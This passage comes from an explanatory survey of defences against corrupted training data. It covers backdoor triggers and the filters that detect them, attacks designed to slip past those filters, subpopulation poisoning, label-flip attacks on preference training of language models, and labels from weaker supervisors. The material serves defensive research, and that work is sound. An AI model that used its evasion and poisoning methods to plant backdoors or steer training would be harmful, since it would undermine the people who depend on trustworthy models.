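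3. Train as usual on all the data for 60 passes.
4. For the last 20 passes, lower the loss on the other pictures and raise it on those set aside.

The last step, raising the loss on the pictures set aside, works much better than removing them. If a tenth of the pictures are marked, setting aside 1 per cent leaves 9 per cent in the data. When Li and colleagues retrained the network without the pictures they had set aside, the trigger still worked every time, but raising the loss on those pictures reduced the success rate to 3 per cent. All the marked pictures depend on the same link between the mark and the label, so breaking it for a few of them breaks it for the rest.

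The method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent, though the most resistant attack still succeeded 30 per cent of the time. It also limited six attacks that marked only 500 pictures to success rates of at most 13 per cent. Attacks that blended the mark into the whole picture were harder to counter, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because clean pictures can contain similar patterns.

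A defender usually doesn't know how many pictures are marked, or whether any are, and so can't be sure whether to remove the pictures with the highest loss or the lowest. If a tenth of the pictures are marked and all have low loss, removing the 2 per cent with the highest loss discards only clean pictures and raises the marked share to 10.2 per cent. Setting aside the 1 per cent with the lowest loss also isolates only clean pictures if there are 250 marked ones and they have high loss. Testing accuracy on clean pictures would not reveal either mistake.

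But a wrong guess reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 data without any marked pictures, Li and colleagues' method lowered it by 0.7 percentage points. A defender could therefore use both early trimming, in case few pictures are marked, and unlearning, in case many are, although neither study tested the combination.

More recent work still looks for marked examples among those with the lowest loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean examples have loss as low as marked ones even after training, and separates the two by repeated splitting. The method selects the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of marked examples, and makes the model unlearn the other half. Even more of the marked examples then have low loss, so the next selection contains a still higher share of them. Repeating this produces a model that has learned the backdoor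 especially well. The defender uses that model to find and remove the marked examples, then trains a new model on the rest.

Other defences test how a classifier's predictions change when a picture is altered. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes one that multiplies the picture's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it usually does if the picture contains a trigger. Another compares predictions on corrupted copies of a picture. These predictions vary more when the picture contains a trigger.

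### Traces inside the network

Tran and colleagues look for marked pictures in the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes to describe each picture's features before choosing a label. A small mark changes the raw pixels little compared with the ordinary variation between pictures. But because the mark alone predicts the false label, training amplifies it, and the representations of marked pictures end up far from those of other pictures with the same label.

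To find pictures with planted triggers, Tran and colleagues use a version of the spectral filter. They train a network on all the data and, for each label, remove the pictures whose representations are most extreme along the direction of greatest variance. They then retrain the network from scratch.

The method works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the false share of the pictures under one label, Δ the distance between the average representations of clean and marked pictures, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If

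$$\Delta^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}$$

then some cutoff along the direction of greatest variance puts all but a share ε of the marked pictures on one side and all but a share ε of the clean ones on the other. The gap between the groups adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line that joins their averages. Under the condition this is nearly 6σ² when ε is small, so the direction of greatest variance must lie close to that line. With 5 per cent false pictures, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and with 1 per cent, about 24σ. The constants are not the best possible, but small attacks are harder to detect in this way.

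In the main tests on CIFAR-10, removal and retraining brought the attack's success rate to within about 1 percentage point of the rate for a network that had never seen the mark. In most cases the filter removed nearly every marked picture. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but that attack was already weak, with a success rate of 74 per cent before filtering, and it succeeded only 2 per cent of the time after retraining. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the ordinary variation within a label, and the filter still worked. The filter failed when they applied it directly to the pixels.

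Researchers are still refining the method for other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies it for models trained on program code. All the attacks tested on these models succeeded every time, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

An attacker who knows about such filters can try to prevent the separation. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) began by testing six known attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned pictures. All six left a visible separation between poisoned and clean pictures. SPECTRE, the strongest of four filters based on this separation, removed at least 96 per cent of the poisoned pictures and only 0.2 per cent of the clean ones. The filter of Tran and colleagues removed between 54 and 98 per cent of the poisoned pictures.

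Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks to suppress the separation without interfering with training. SPECTRE removed 7 per cent of the false pictures in one attack and none in the other. After retraining, the triggers still worked on 69 and 95 per cent of marked test pictures, and accuracy on unmarked ones stayed close to 92 per cent. The other three filters did little better.

The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 false pictures. Even with 150, someone who knew which pictures were false could see a small difference between the two groups. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data can eliminate that difference.

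### Triggers that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem is not limited to any particular filter. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then tended to make the trained network classify them as cats. Every label in the training set was correct, and similar pictures could have come from people who put hats on their cats.

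Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Their argument resembles the one about two populations that produce the same contaminated data, but it is less exact. The error floor has a formula for normal distributions, but the argument about images relies on examples and on the lack of an adequate formal description of natural images.

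If they are right, every defence relies on some assumption, and an attacker can look for a way to violate it.

| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Marked and clean pictures have separate representations | The attacker suppresses the separation, as Qi and colleagues did |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small change to the pixels | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
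| Marked pictures do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The marked pictures have correct labels and are useful examples of their class |
| Features found in many pictures are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy also depends on features found in only a few pictures |

The last assumption underlies the method of Levine and Feizi, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote.

### Looking for the strongest feature

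Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, they consider a picture that has some feature φ and is not in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly a network favours the recorded label of such a picture, on average, when exactly k training pictures have the feature. The strength is the effect of one more:

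$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A few pictures of a rare dog breed greatly improve recognition of that breed, so its distinctive look is a strong feature, while grass is a weak one. For a successful trigger, $g_\phi$ must be low when no training pictures have the mark and high when all the attacker's pictures are included, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. The assumption is that at a given point in this range, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in as many pictures.

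The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, so Khaddaj and colleagues detect it from how training pictures affect one another. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that picture from which other pictures were in its training half. The formula's weights estimate how much each of the other pictures helps the network fit that one. Pictures with the trigger help one another strongly, so the method searches for groups with unusually strong mutual influence and removes the tenth of the data that appears in them most often. The search is approximate because finding the best group exactly is NP-hard.

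The table gives percentage accuracy on test pictures marked with the trigger, for four of the eight attacks tested. In the attacks with correct labels, the attacker marks only pictures that already belong to the target class. Accuracy on unmarked pictures was about 87 per cent without a defence. One of the defences compared is a 2021 method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on marked pictures does not improve accuracy on unmarked ones.

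| Attack | Share marked | No defence | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| False labels | 5% | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Correct labels, adversarial version | 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, plain version | 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The new method kept accuracy on marked pictures between 83 and 85 per cent in all eight attacks. Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better in six attacks but much worse in the last one in the table. Tran and colleagues' filter, which was very effective in their own tests, hardly helped against either of the false-label attacks shown here.

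Achieving this consistency lowered accuracy on unmarked pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It also required training 100,000 networks, which is infeasible for large models.

The assumption also failed at first in one of the eight attacks, which put the trigger and a false label on 5 per cent of the pictures. The network was trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, which contained about 1,250 marked pictures. These were enough for it to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random subsets of 30 per cent instead, the strength rose and the method worked. They could diagnose the problem because, unlike a real defender, they knew which pictures were marked.

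The strongest feature may be a natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a more effective trigger than the attacker's mark, so a defence has no reason to flag the mark first. But removing the pictures that contain the natural feature would delete correct examples, such as pictures of cats that really were wearing hats.

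## Rare groups: correct examples removed as outliers

Correct examples can fit a model as badly as false ones. When a small group of people differs from the majority, a model fitted mostly to the majority fits the group badly, and trimming removes the group's records as if they were errors.

### One table with two explanations

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, each with a blood test result and a diagnosis. For 950 of them, a high result means illness and a low one means health. For the other 50, who carry a rare gene, the reverse is true. Half of each group has a high result.

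| Blood test | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| High | 475 | 25 |
| Low | 25 | 475 |

A model that uses only the blood test is most accurate when it predicts illness after a high result. It fits 950 records and misfits the 50 carriers, so trimming the worst-fitted 5 per cent removes exactly those 50. The model then fits the remaining data perfectly. It is right for 95 per cent of new patients but wrong for every carrier.

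The same table could arise if the gene did not exist and a clerk had entered a random 5 per cent of the diagnoses wrongly. Trimming would then have removed exactly the errors, and the model would be right for every patient. The 50 records have the same loss in both cases, and collecting more records would increase the counts in the table without changing their proportions.

The simple model is wrong about the carriers even without trimming. Trimming does harm when a better model becomes possible. If the hospital also recorded who has the gene, a model could fit all 1,000 records correctly, but only if the carriers were still in the data. Recording the gene would also make random errors an implausible explanation, since they would not all fall on carriers. It would not rule out structured noise, which could arise if a clinic treated only carriers and swapped its two diagnosis codes.

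### Giving the worst-fitted points more weight

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives more weight to high-loss examples, which trimming would remove. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses DRO to protect groups that nobody has labelled, such as people whose accent a speech recogniser handles badly. Ordinary training can neglect a small group because it contributes little to the average loss. Its members may then stop using the system, which leaves even less data about them for the next round of training.

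DRO minimises the worst average loss over all distributions Q that are close to the training distribution P:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

Here D measures how much Q differs from P, and r is the largest difference allowed. If r is large enough, one of the distributions Q covers only the small group, so a low DRO loss guarantees a low average loss for that group. The learner has to know roughly how small the group might be but doesn't need to know who belongs to it.

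The simplest version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss over the worst-fitted share α of the data and ignores the other points. Hashimoto and colleagues used a version that also ignores points whose loss is below a cutoff, but gives the others more weight the further their loss exceeds it.

One of their examples shows how DRO can help or harm. Ninety per cent of the points lie around −1 and 10 per cent around 1, and each point's loss is its distance from the estimate. Ordinary training returns about −1, while DRO returns a value close to 0. This halves the loss on the smaller group, which is a benefit if that group is real. But if the group is false, the correct answer is about −1, and DRO's estimate is off by nearly 1.

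Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people. They trained text-completion systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, then paid people to retype tweets with the systems' help. Because following real users over time would have cost too much, they ran a simulation based on survey answers. When African-American English tweets were the minority, DRO raised median satisfaction for those tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

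The danger grows as the protected group gets smaller. If 5 per cent of the labels are false and those examples have the highest losses, CVaR with α = 10 per cent trains on the 10 per cent of examples with the highest losses, and half of those have false labels. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that high-loss points created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority. They left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist false data.

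### Dropping the worst points, then emphasising the next worst

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that DRO was less accurate than ordinary training on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and that its accuracy fluctuated widely. From the 5,049 training records, they removed the 200 with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO became accurate and stable on the rest. Flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels then harmed DRO's performance badly but ordinary training's only slightly.

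The flipped labels are the better evidence that false data harm DRO, because nobody knows how many of the 1,000 removed records were false. *Contextures* (2025), which recounts the experiment, notes that not all the removed records were outliers.

DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues proposed, combines trimming with DRO:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute their losses.
2. Drop the share ε with the highest loss.
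3. Apply DRO to the rest. With CVaR, this means averaging the loss over the worst-fitted share α of what remains.
4. Update the model once to reduce that average, then draw a new batch.

They tested it on COMPAS and two larger data sets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, which the model sorts by whether the person has blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, which it sorts by whether they are toxic. On CelebA they used batches of 400 with ε = 0.5 per cent and α = 20 per cent, so each update left out the two photographs the model fitted worst, used the next-worst 80 or so, and left out the rest.

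The table shows average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, both in per cent. They defined 4 groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the other datasets.

| Data | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | CVaR: average | CVaR: worst group | DORO with CVaR: average | DORO with CVaR: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
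| CelebA | 95.0 | 53.9 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 | 64.6 | 89.1 | 63.9 | 90.5 | 68.0 |

On CelebA, DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by about 2 points. On COMPAS, the differences were below one point.

These results depend on group labels, although training does not use them. Zhai and colleagues saved models throughout training and picked the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. When they picked by average accuracy instead, DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 45.4 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for ordinary training.

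DORO also needs the false points to have higher losses than the rare group. In the hospital example, setting ε to 5 per cent would remove all the carriers, just as trimming does. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased to 0.5 per cent, then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that this value is close to the share of false data in the dataset.

They also prove a bound. Let σ² be an upper limit on the average squared loss over clean data, and α the share of the smallest group. The average loss of the worst group is then at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and

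$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

A group with share α of the data has an average loss of at most $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$ even without this bound, so the bound adds information only if the share of false data, ε, is below about α/9. For a group of 5 per cent, that means less than 0.6 per cent false data. Blond men make up 0.85 per cent of the CelebA training photographs, so the limit for them is about 0.1 per cent, well below the conjectured 0.5 per cent.

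No method can entirely avoid the conflict between removing false examples and keeping rare correct ones. In a simplified version of the proof by Zhai and colleagues, model A has zero loss on 95 per cent of the data and a loss of 10 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 2.5 on everything. The aim is a low average loss over the tenth of the clean data with the highest loss. If the 5 per cent are genuine, this average is 5 for A and 2.5 for B. If they are false, it is 0 for A and 2.5 for B. The available data are the same in both cases, so choosing either model gives a result 2.5 worse than the other in one of them.

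Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's algorithm has no proven limit on its error or running time. They give a fast method for certain linear models that has an error of order √ε and uses robust averages during training, like those of the spectral filter. Unlike DORO, this method guards against the inputs shifting by a limited average distance. Its objective reduces to the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients, so it gives no extra weight to a badly fitted group.

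*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a filter like DORO's to another version of DRO. Its convergence result holds if filtering can remove the outliers' destabilising effect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) replaces the average loss with a median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages the loss in each block and takes the median of those averages.

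### What rare examples contribute

Some groups are so small that the training data contain only one example of them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much networks rely on such examples. They define the memorisation of a training example as

$$\Pr[\text{correct on it after training with it}]-\Pr[\text{correct on it after training without it}]$$

A high value means the network does not learn the right label from the other examples. The value was estimated by training thousands of networks on random 70 per cent subsets of the data and comparing those trained with each example to those trained without it.

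On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training pictures had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but some of the memorised pictures were mislabelled, and training on those would be expected to lower accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training pictures that strongly affected whether a model classified a particular test picture correctly. They found 1,462 test pictures, 2.9 per cent of the test set, that depended strongly on at least one memorised training picture, and 1,298 of these depended on only one. In most cases the training and test pictures were clearly alike. Removing the training picture as an outlier would therefore make the model more likely to misclassify the similar test picture.

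According to one theory, a learner may be unable to distinguish a useful example from a rare group from a mislabelled one. Each is the only example of its kind, and a model trained on the rest of the data would predict a different label for it. To learn the useful examples, the learner must then memorise some mislabelled ones too.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to withstand small malicious changes to pictures, and dropped part of the CIFAR-10 dataset early in training to save time. Dropping the hardest examples, those with the highest loss, reduced accuracy mainly on unaltered pictures and did only slightly more harm than dropping examples at random. Dropping those with the lowest loss did much more harm. These results are averages over all test pictures, so accuracy on rare kinds of picture could have fallen further.

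### Hard examples and wrong labels

Many methods for finding wrong labels still treat difficulty as a sign of error. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, study two losses that do this after a first pass of ordinary training. One ignores any example whose recorded label has a predicted probability p below a cutoff. The other is

$$-p^\gamma\ln p$$

which falls again when p is below $e^{-1/\gamma}$. With γ = 1, training pushes the network away from any recorded label to which it gives a probability below 37 per cent. If the label is correct but belongs to a rare kind of picture, the network learns to reject it.

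The paper reports that these losses beat existing ones at finding wrong labels in nearly all its tests. The main measure combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. It does not measure whether the false alarms fall mostly on one rare group. This omission matters less if experts review the flagged examples, as the paper suggests for one use, than if a program deletes them.

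A gentler option is to give high-loss examples less weight instead of removing them. *LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for instance, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Every example keeps at least 5 per cent of full weight, because a high loss can come from either a wrong label or a hard case.

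On nine small data sets with artificial label errors, the average log loss on clean labels was 0.438 without calibration. Calibration after trimming raised it to 0.487, while calibration with reduced weights lowered it to 0.409. Reduced weights also improved calibration for the rarer class but widened the gap between the classes. When 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, log loss was lowest without calibration.

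### Poisoning aimed at one group

An attacker can exploit the scarcity of data about a small group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that make a model misclassify the members of one group. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines the goal as reducing accuracy for the group as much as possible without affecting anyone else. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, because the model misclassifies unmodified examples from the group.

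If a group makes up a share α of the clean data and all the false examples imitate its members, then the false share of the examples that appear to come from the group is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\alpha}$$

Suppose 99 of 9,900 clean records come from the group, and an attacker adds 100 records that look like the group's but have the opposite label. Only 1 per cent of the data set is false, but the false records outnumber the true ones within the group. A model that follows the majority label for each kind of record is wrong about every member of the group, while its error on all clean records rises by only 1 percentage point. As in the college admissions example, trimming then removes the group's true records.

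Jagielski and colleagues report that their attacks worked on various data sets and models, and that existing defences had clear limits against them. They also prove that, under some assumptions, no defence is possible. DRO would not solve the problem in the example either, because it would give more weight to whichever of the two sets of records the model fitted worse.

### Group labels and a second annotation

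With group labels, a developer can measure the error for each group, which would expose the attack if the test labels were correct. The developer can also trim within groups. In the hospital example, dropping 5 per cent of each group would remove only two or three of the 50 carriers. But group labels do not show whether the recorded diagnoses are right, and trimming within the poisoned group would still favour the false examples, because they are the majority there.

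Developers often lack group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues note that many services do not ask users for sensitive information and may not know in advance which groups need protection. The individual pictures that models memorise in ImageNet belong to groups that developers would be unlikely to think of labelling.

The hospital could check the diagnoses directly by annotating only the 50 suspect records a second time, using an independent method. A method that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would contradict about 47 of the diagnoses if they were random errors, and confirm about 47 if they were correct. Three records would probably be enough, because the chance that the method would repeat three random errors is one in 8,000. A trusted sample drawn at random from all patients would be less efficient, because it would need 59 records to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one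 carrier.

The calculation fails if both annotations share the same mistakes, and the paid workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 tended to mislabel the same pictures. For rare groups, a second annotation could even do harm. A doctor who had never heard of the gene and relied on the blood test would overturn all 50 correct diagnoses. The second annotation has to use evidence that does not depend on the majority's rule, such as an examination of the diseased tissue.

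## Language models: preference labels, weaker supervisors and model-written data

The hospital could check its suspect records by an independent method, but developers of language models often can't check their training data this way. People may disagree about which of two answers is better, and for hard tasks the best available labels may come from a weaker model than the one being trained. Text written by another model can also pass on a trait that no reader would notice in it.

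### Learning from preferences

Once a language model can predict text, developers usually train it further on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to a prompt someone preferred. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. If x is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

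Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, β is a constant, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number z measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Flipping the label changes z to −z.

When training starts from the reference model, z is zero for every pair, so correct and flipped labels have the same loss of 0.69. If the model later favours the better answer by z = 2, a correct label has a loss of 0.13 and a flipped one 2.13. Loss can therefore reveal flipped labels only after the model has learned mainly from correct ones.

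### Trimming by potential harm

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, trim pairs by how much harm a flip could do instead of by their loss. In their model, the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of its features. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. Each training step moves the weights in proportion to

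$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v$$

for a correct label and $-\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$ for a flipped one. The difference is always βv, whatever the current weights are, so a defender can compute its size, $s=\beta\|v\|$, before training begins.

Swapping the two answers reverses v but does not change its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot change these scores, whereas the attackers in the spam and image examples could influence the losses and class centres. For the same reason, the scores contain no information about which labels are false. The method drops the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

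Yang and colleagues prove a worst-case limit. Let N be the number of pairs, $s_{(j)}$ the j-th highest score, and δ the highest score that survives trimming. The average gradient (the direction and size of a training step) then differs from the one on clean, untrimmed data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the loss of correct labels, and the second covers the flipped labels that remain after trimming. Both depend on the share of flipped labels rather than their number, so more data from the same source does not lower the limit. The formula does not show that trimming helps, because without any defence K flips can change the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is smaller than the limit with trimming. Whether trimming helps depends on which labels the attacker flips.

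### Targeted and random flips

Yang and colleagues used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a data set drawn from Reddit. A small, fixed text encoder turned each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, and training adjusted only the weights on those numbers. The team flipped 30 per cent of the labels in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or in a targeted attack meant to steer the model towards a policy the attacker had chosen. The defender knew how many labels had been flipped but not which ones.

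The table shows how far each trained model is from one trained with plain DPO on clean labels. Distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for 100 candidate answers, over 5,000 held-out prompts. Zero means the models assign the same probabilities. The divergence does not measure the quality of the answers. The "penalty" discourages weights far from their starting values.

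| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest scores | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Less weight on high-loss pairs | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| More weight on high-loss pairs | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

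When the flips fell on the highest scores, trimming removed all of them. The remaining distance of 0.018 came from losing 30 per cent of the data, since trimming the same pairs from clean data gave the same distance. The softer version gave a distance of only 0.007 on clean data.

Against targeted flips, trimming alone was worse than no defence. It removed only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs, discarding 27,768 correct labels and leaving the same number of false ones, which still made up a quarter of the remaining data. Trimming did help when combined with the penalty, but the penalty alone accounted for most of the improvement over plain DPO.

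Under random flips, by contrast, adding trimming to the penalty made results slightly worse. Only about 30 per cent of the highest-scoring pairs had false labels, the same share as in the whole data set. Trimming therefore removed about 14,400 false labels and 33,600 correct ones, which left the false share unchanged. Without the penalty, trimming barely helped. Yang and colleagues also compared trimming with dropping the same number of pairs at random, keeping the penalty in both cases. Trimming did better under targeted flips but worse under random flips and on clean data.

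The method in the table closest to small-loss selection gives less weight to high-loss pairs. It weights each pair by $e^{-\text{loss}}$, which equals σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. Under targeted flips, the distance was nearly four times as large with this weighting as with no defence. As in the spam example, correct labels can have higher loss than incorrect ones, and this method then gives them less weight. Giving more weight to high-loss pairs, as distributionally robust optimisation does, kept the distance near 0.1 in every case. But the distance was 0.089 even when all the labels were correct, so that method gave up some accuracy on clean data for its stability.

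The correction for random flips subtracts their expected effect from the loss. It did best when the flips were random and worst when they were targeted.

A developer also has to decide whether the labels are bad enough to justify a defence. In smaller tests on three data sets, with distances measured over two answers instead of 100, trimming with the penalty reduced the distance at 30 per cent targeted flips, from 0.110 to 0.039 on the Reddit data, for example. At 5 per cent, it increased the distance on all three data sets, from 0.015 to 0.030 on the Reddit data. Choosing K is also hard. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the model closest to the clean one on held-out prompts, but a real defender could not make that comparison. For trimming without the penalty, including the softer version, they picked K = 0 in 16 of 18 runs.

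These models were linear, except for some small neural networks that showed the same pattern, and all used a fixed encoder. The results may not carry over to a full language model.

### Labels from a weaker model

Errors in labels from a weaker model are neither random nor malicious. They follow from what that model fails to understand, so they are structured noise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied such labels at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves:

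1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Let it label new examples.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the highest accuracy one could hope for (the ceiling).

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

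If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family and are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | a loss that rewards confidence | from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
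| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at best with a similar-sized one | passing labels up through models of intermediate size | higher recovery, mainly for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | extra training on the answers without the preference labels | about 10 to 20 points more |

The student nearly always did better than its supervisor, although it had trained only on the supervisor's labels. But Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student reproduce those labels exactly, mistakes included, and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy, measured against correct labels, often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language questions,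 stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

The confidence loss adds a term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's label, so the student can keep a confident disagreement instead of learning the supervisor's mistake. Like trimming, this reduces the influence of labels that fit badly. It can work here because the student's predictions come partly from its earlier training on other text, so the false labels did not shape them entirely. If the student had learned the same error from that text, the added term would presumably reinforce it. The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it reduced accuracy on some of the data sets.

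Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Under ordinary training, a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of examples and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, they share mistakes on at least 10 per cent. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and the confidence loss reduced copying further. In early experiments with different kinds of error, Burns and colleagues found that students recovered more of the gap when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. The confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

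Language models may find human errors easy to imitate because they learn from large amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results could be too optimistic. Their results are also average accuracies, with the median taken across data sets for the language questions, so they do not show whether a student model learned one particular kind of error.

### Systematic errors in the supervisor

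Later theory explains which errors the student inherits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that are linear in the labels they train on. In the simplest case, the student can represent only some functions, and training finds the closest one to the supervisor's labels. Let f be the truth and e the supervisor's error, and split each into a part the student can represent (∥) and a part it cannot (⊥). With unlimited data, the mean squared errors are

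$$\text{supervisor: }\|e_\parallel\|^2+\|e_\perp\|^2,\qquad \text{student: }\|e_\parallel\|^2+\|f_\perp\|^2$$

The student inherits all of $e_\parallel$ and filters out $e_\perp$. The filtering agrees with what Burns and colleagues saw for errors that are hard to imitate. More labels from the same supervisor cannot remove $e_\parallel$, so it sets a lower limit on the student's error.

A supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is. Li and Cai give an example in which three inputs u, z and v are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the student can use only u and z. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, and the student learns 2u + z from those predictions.

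| Truth | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on the supervisor's labels hurts in the first case and helps in the second, even though the inputs, labels and trained student are identical in both. As with the two coins, no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases. Adding a second supervisor that predicts −2u + z − v does not distinguish them either.

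Correct labels let the learner choose among several supervisors, and it may not need many. Li and Cai show that the number of labels required depends on how many independent differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. The number of these differences is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors, however large the student is.

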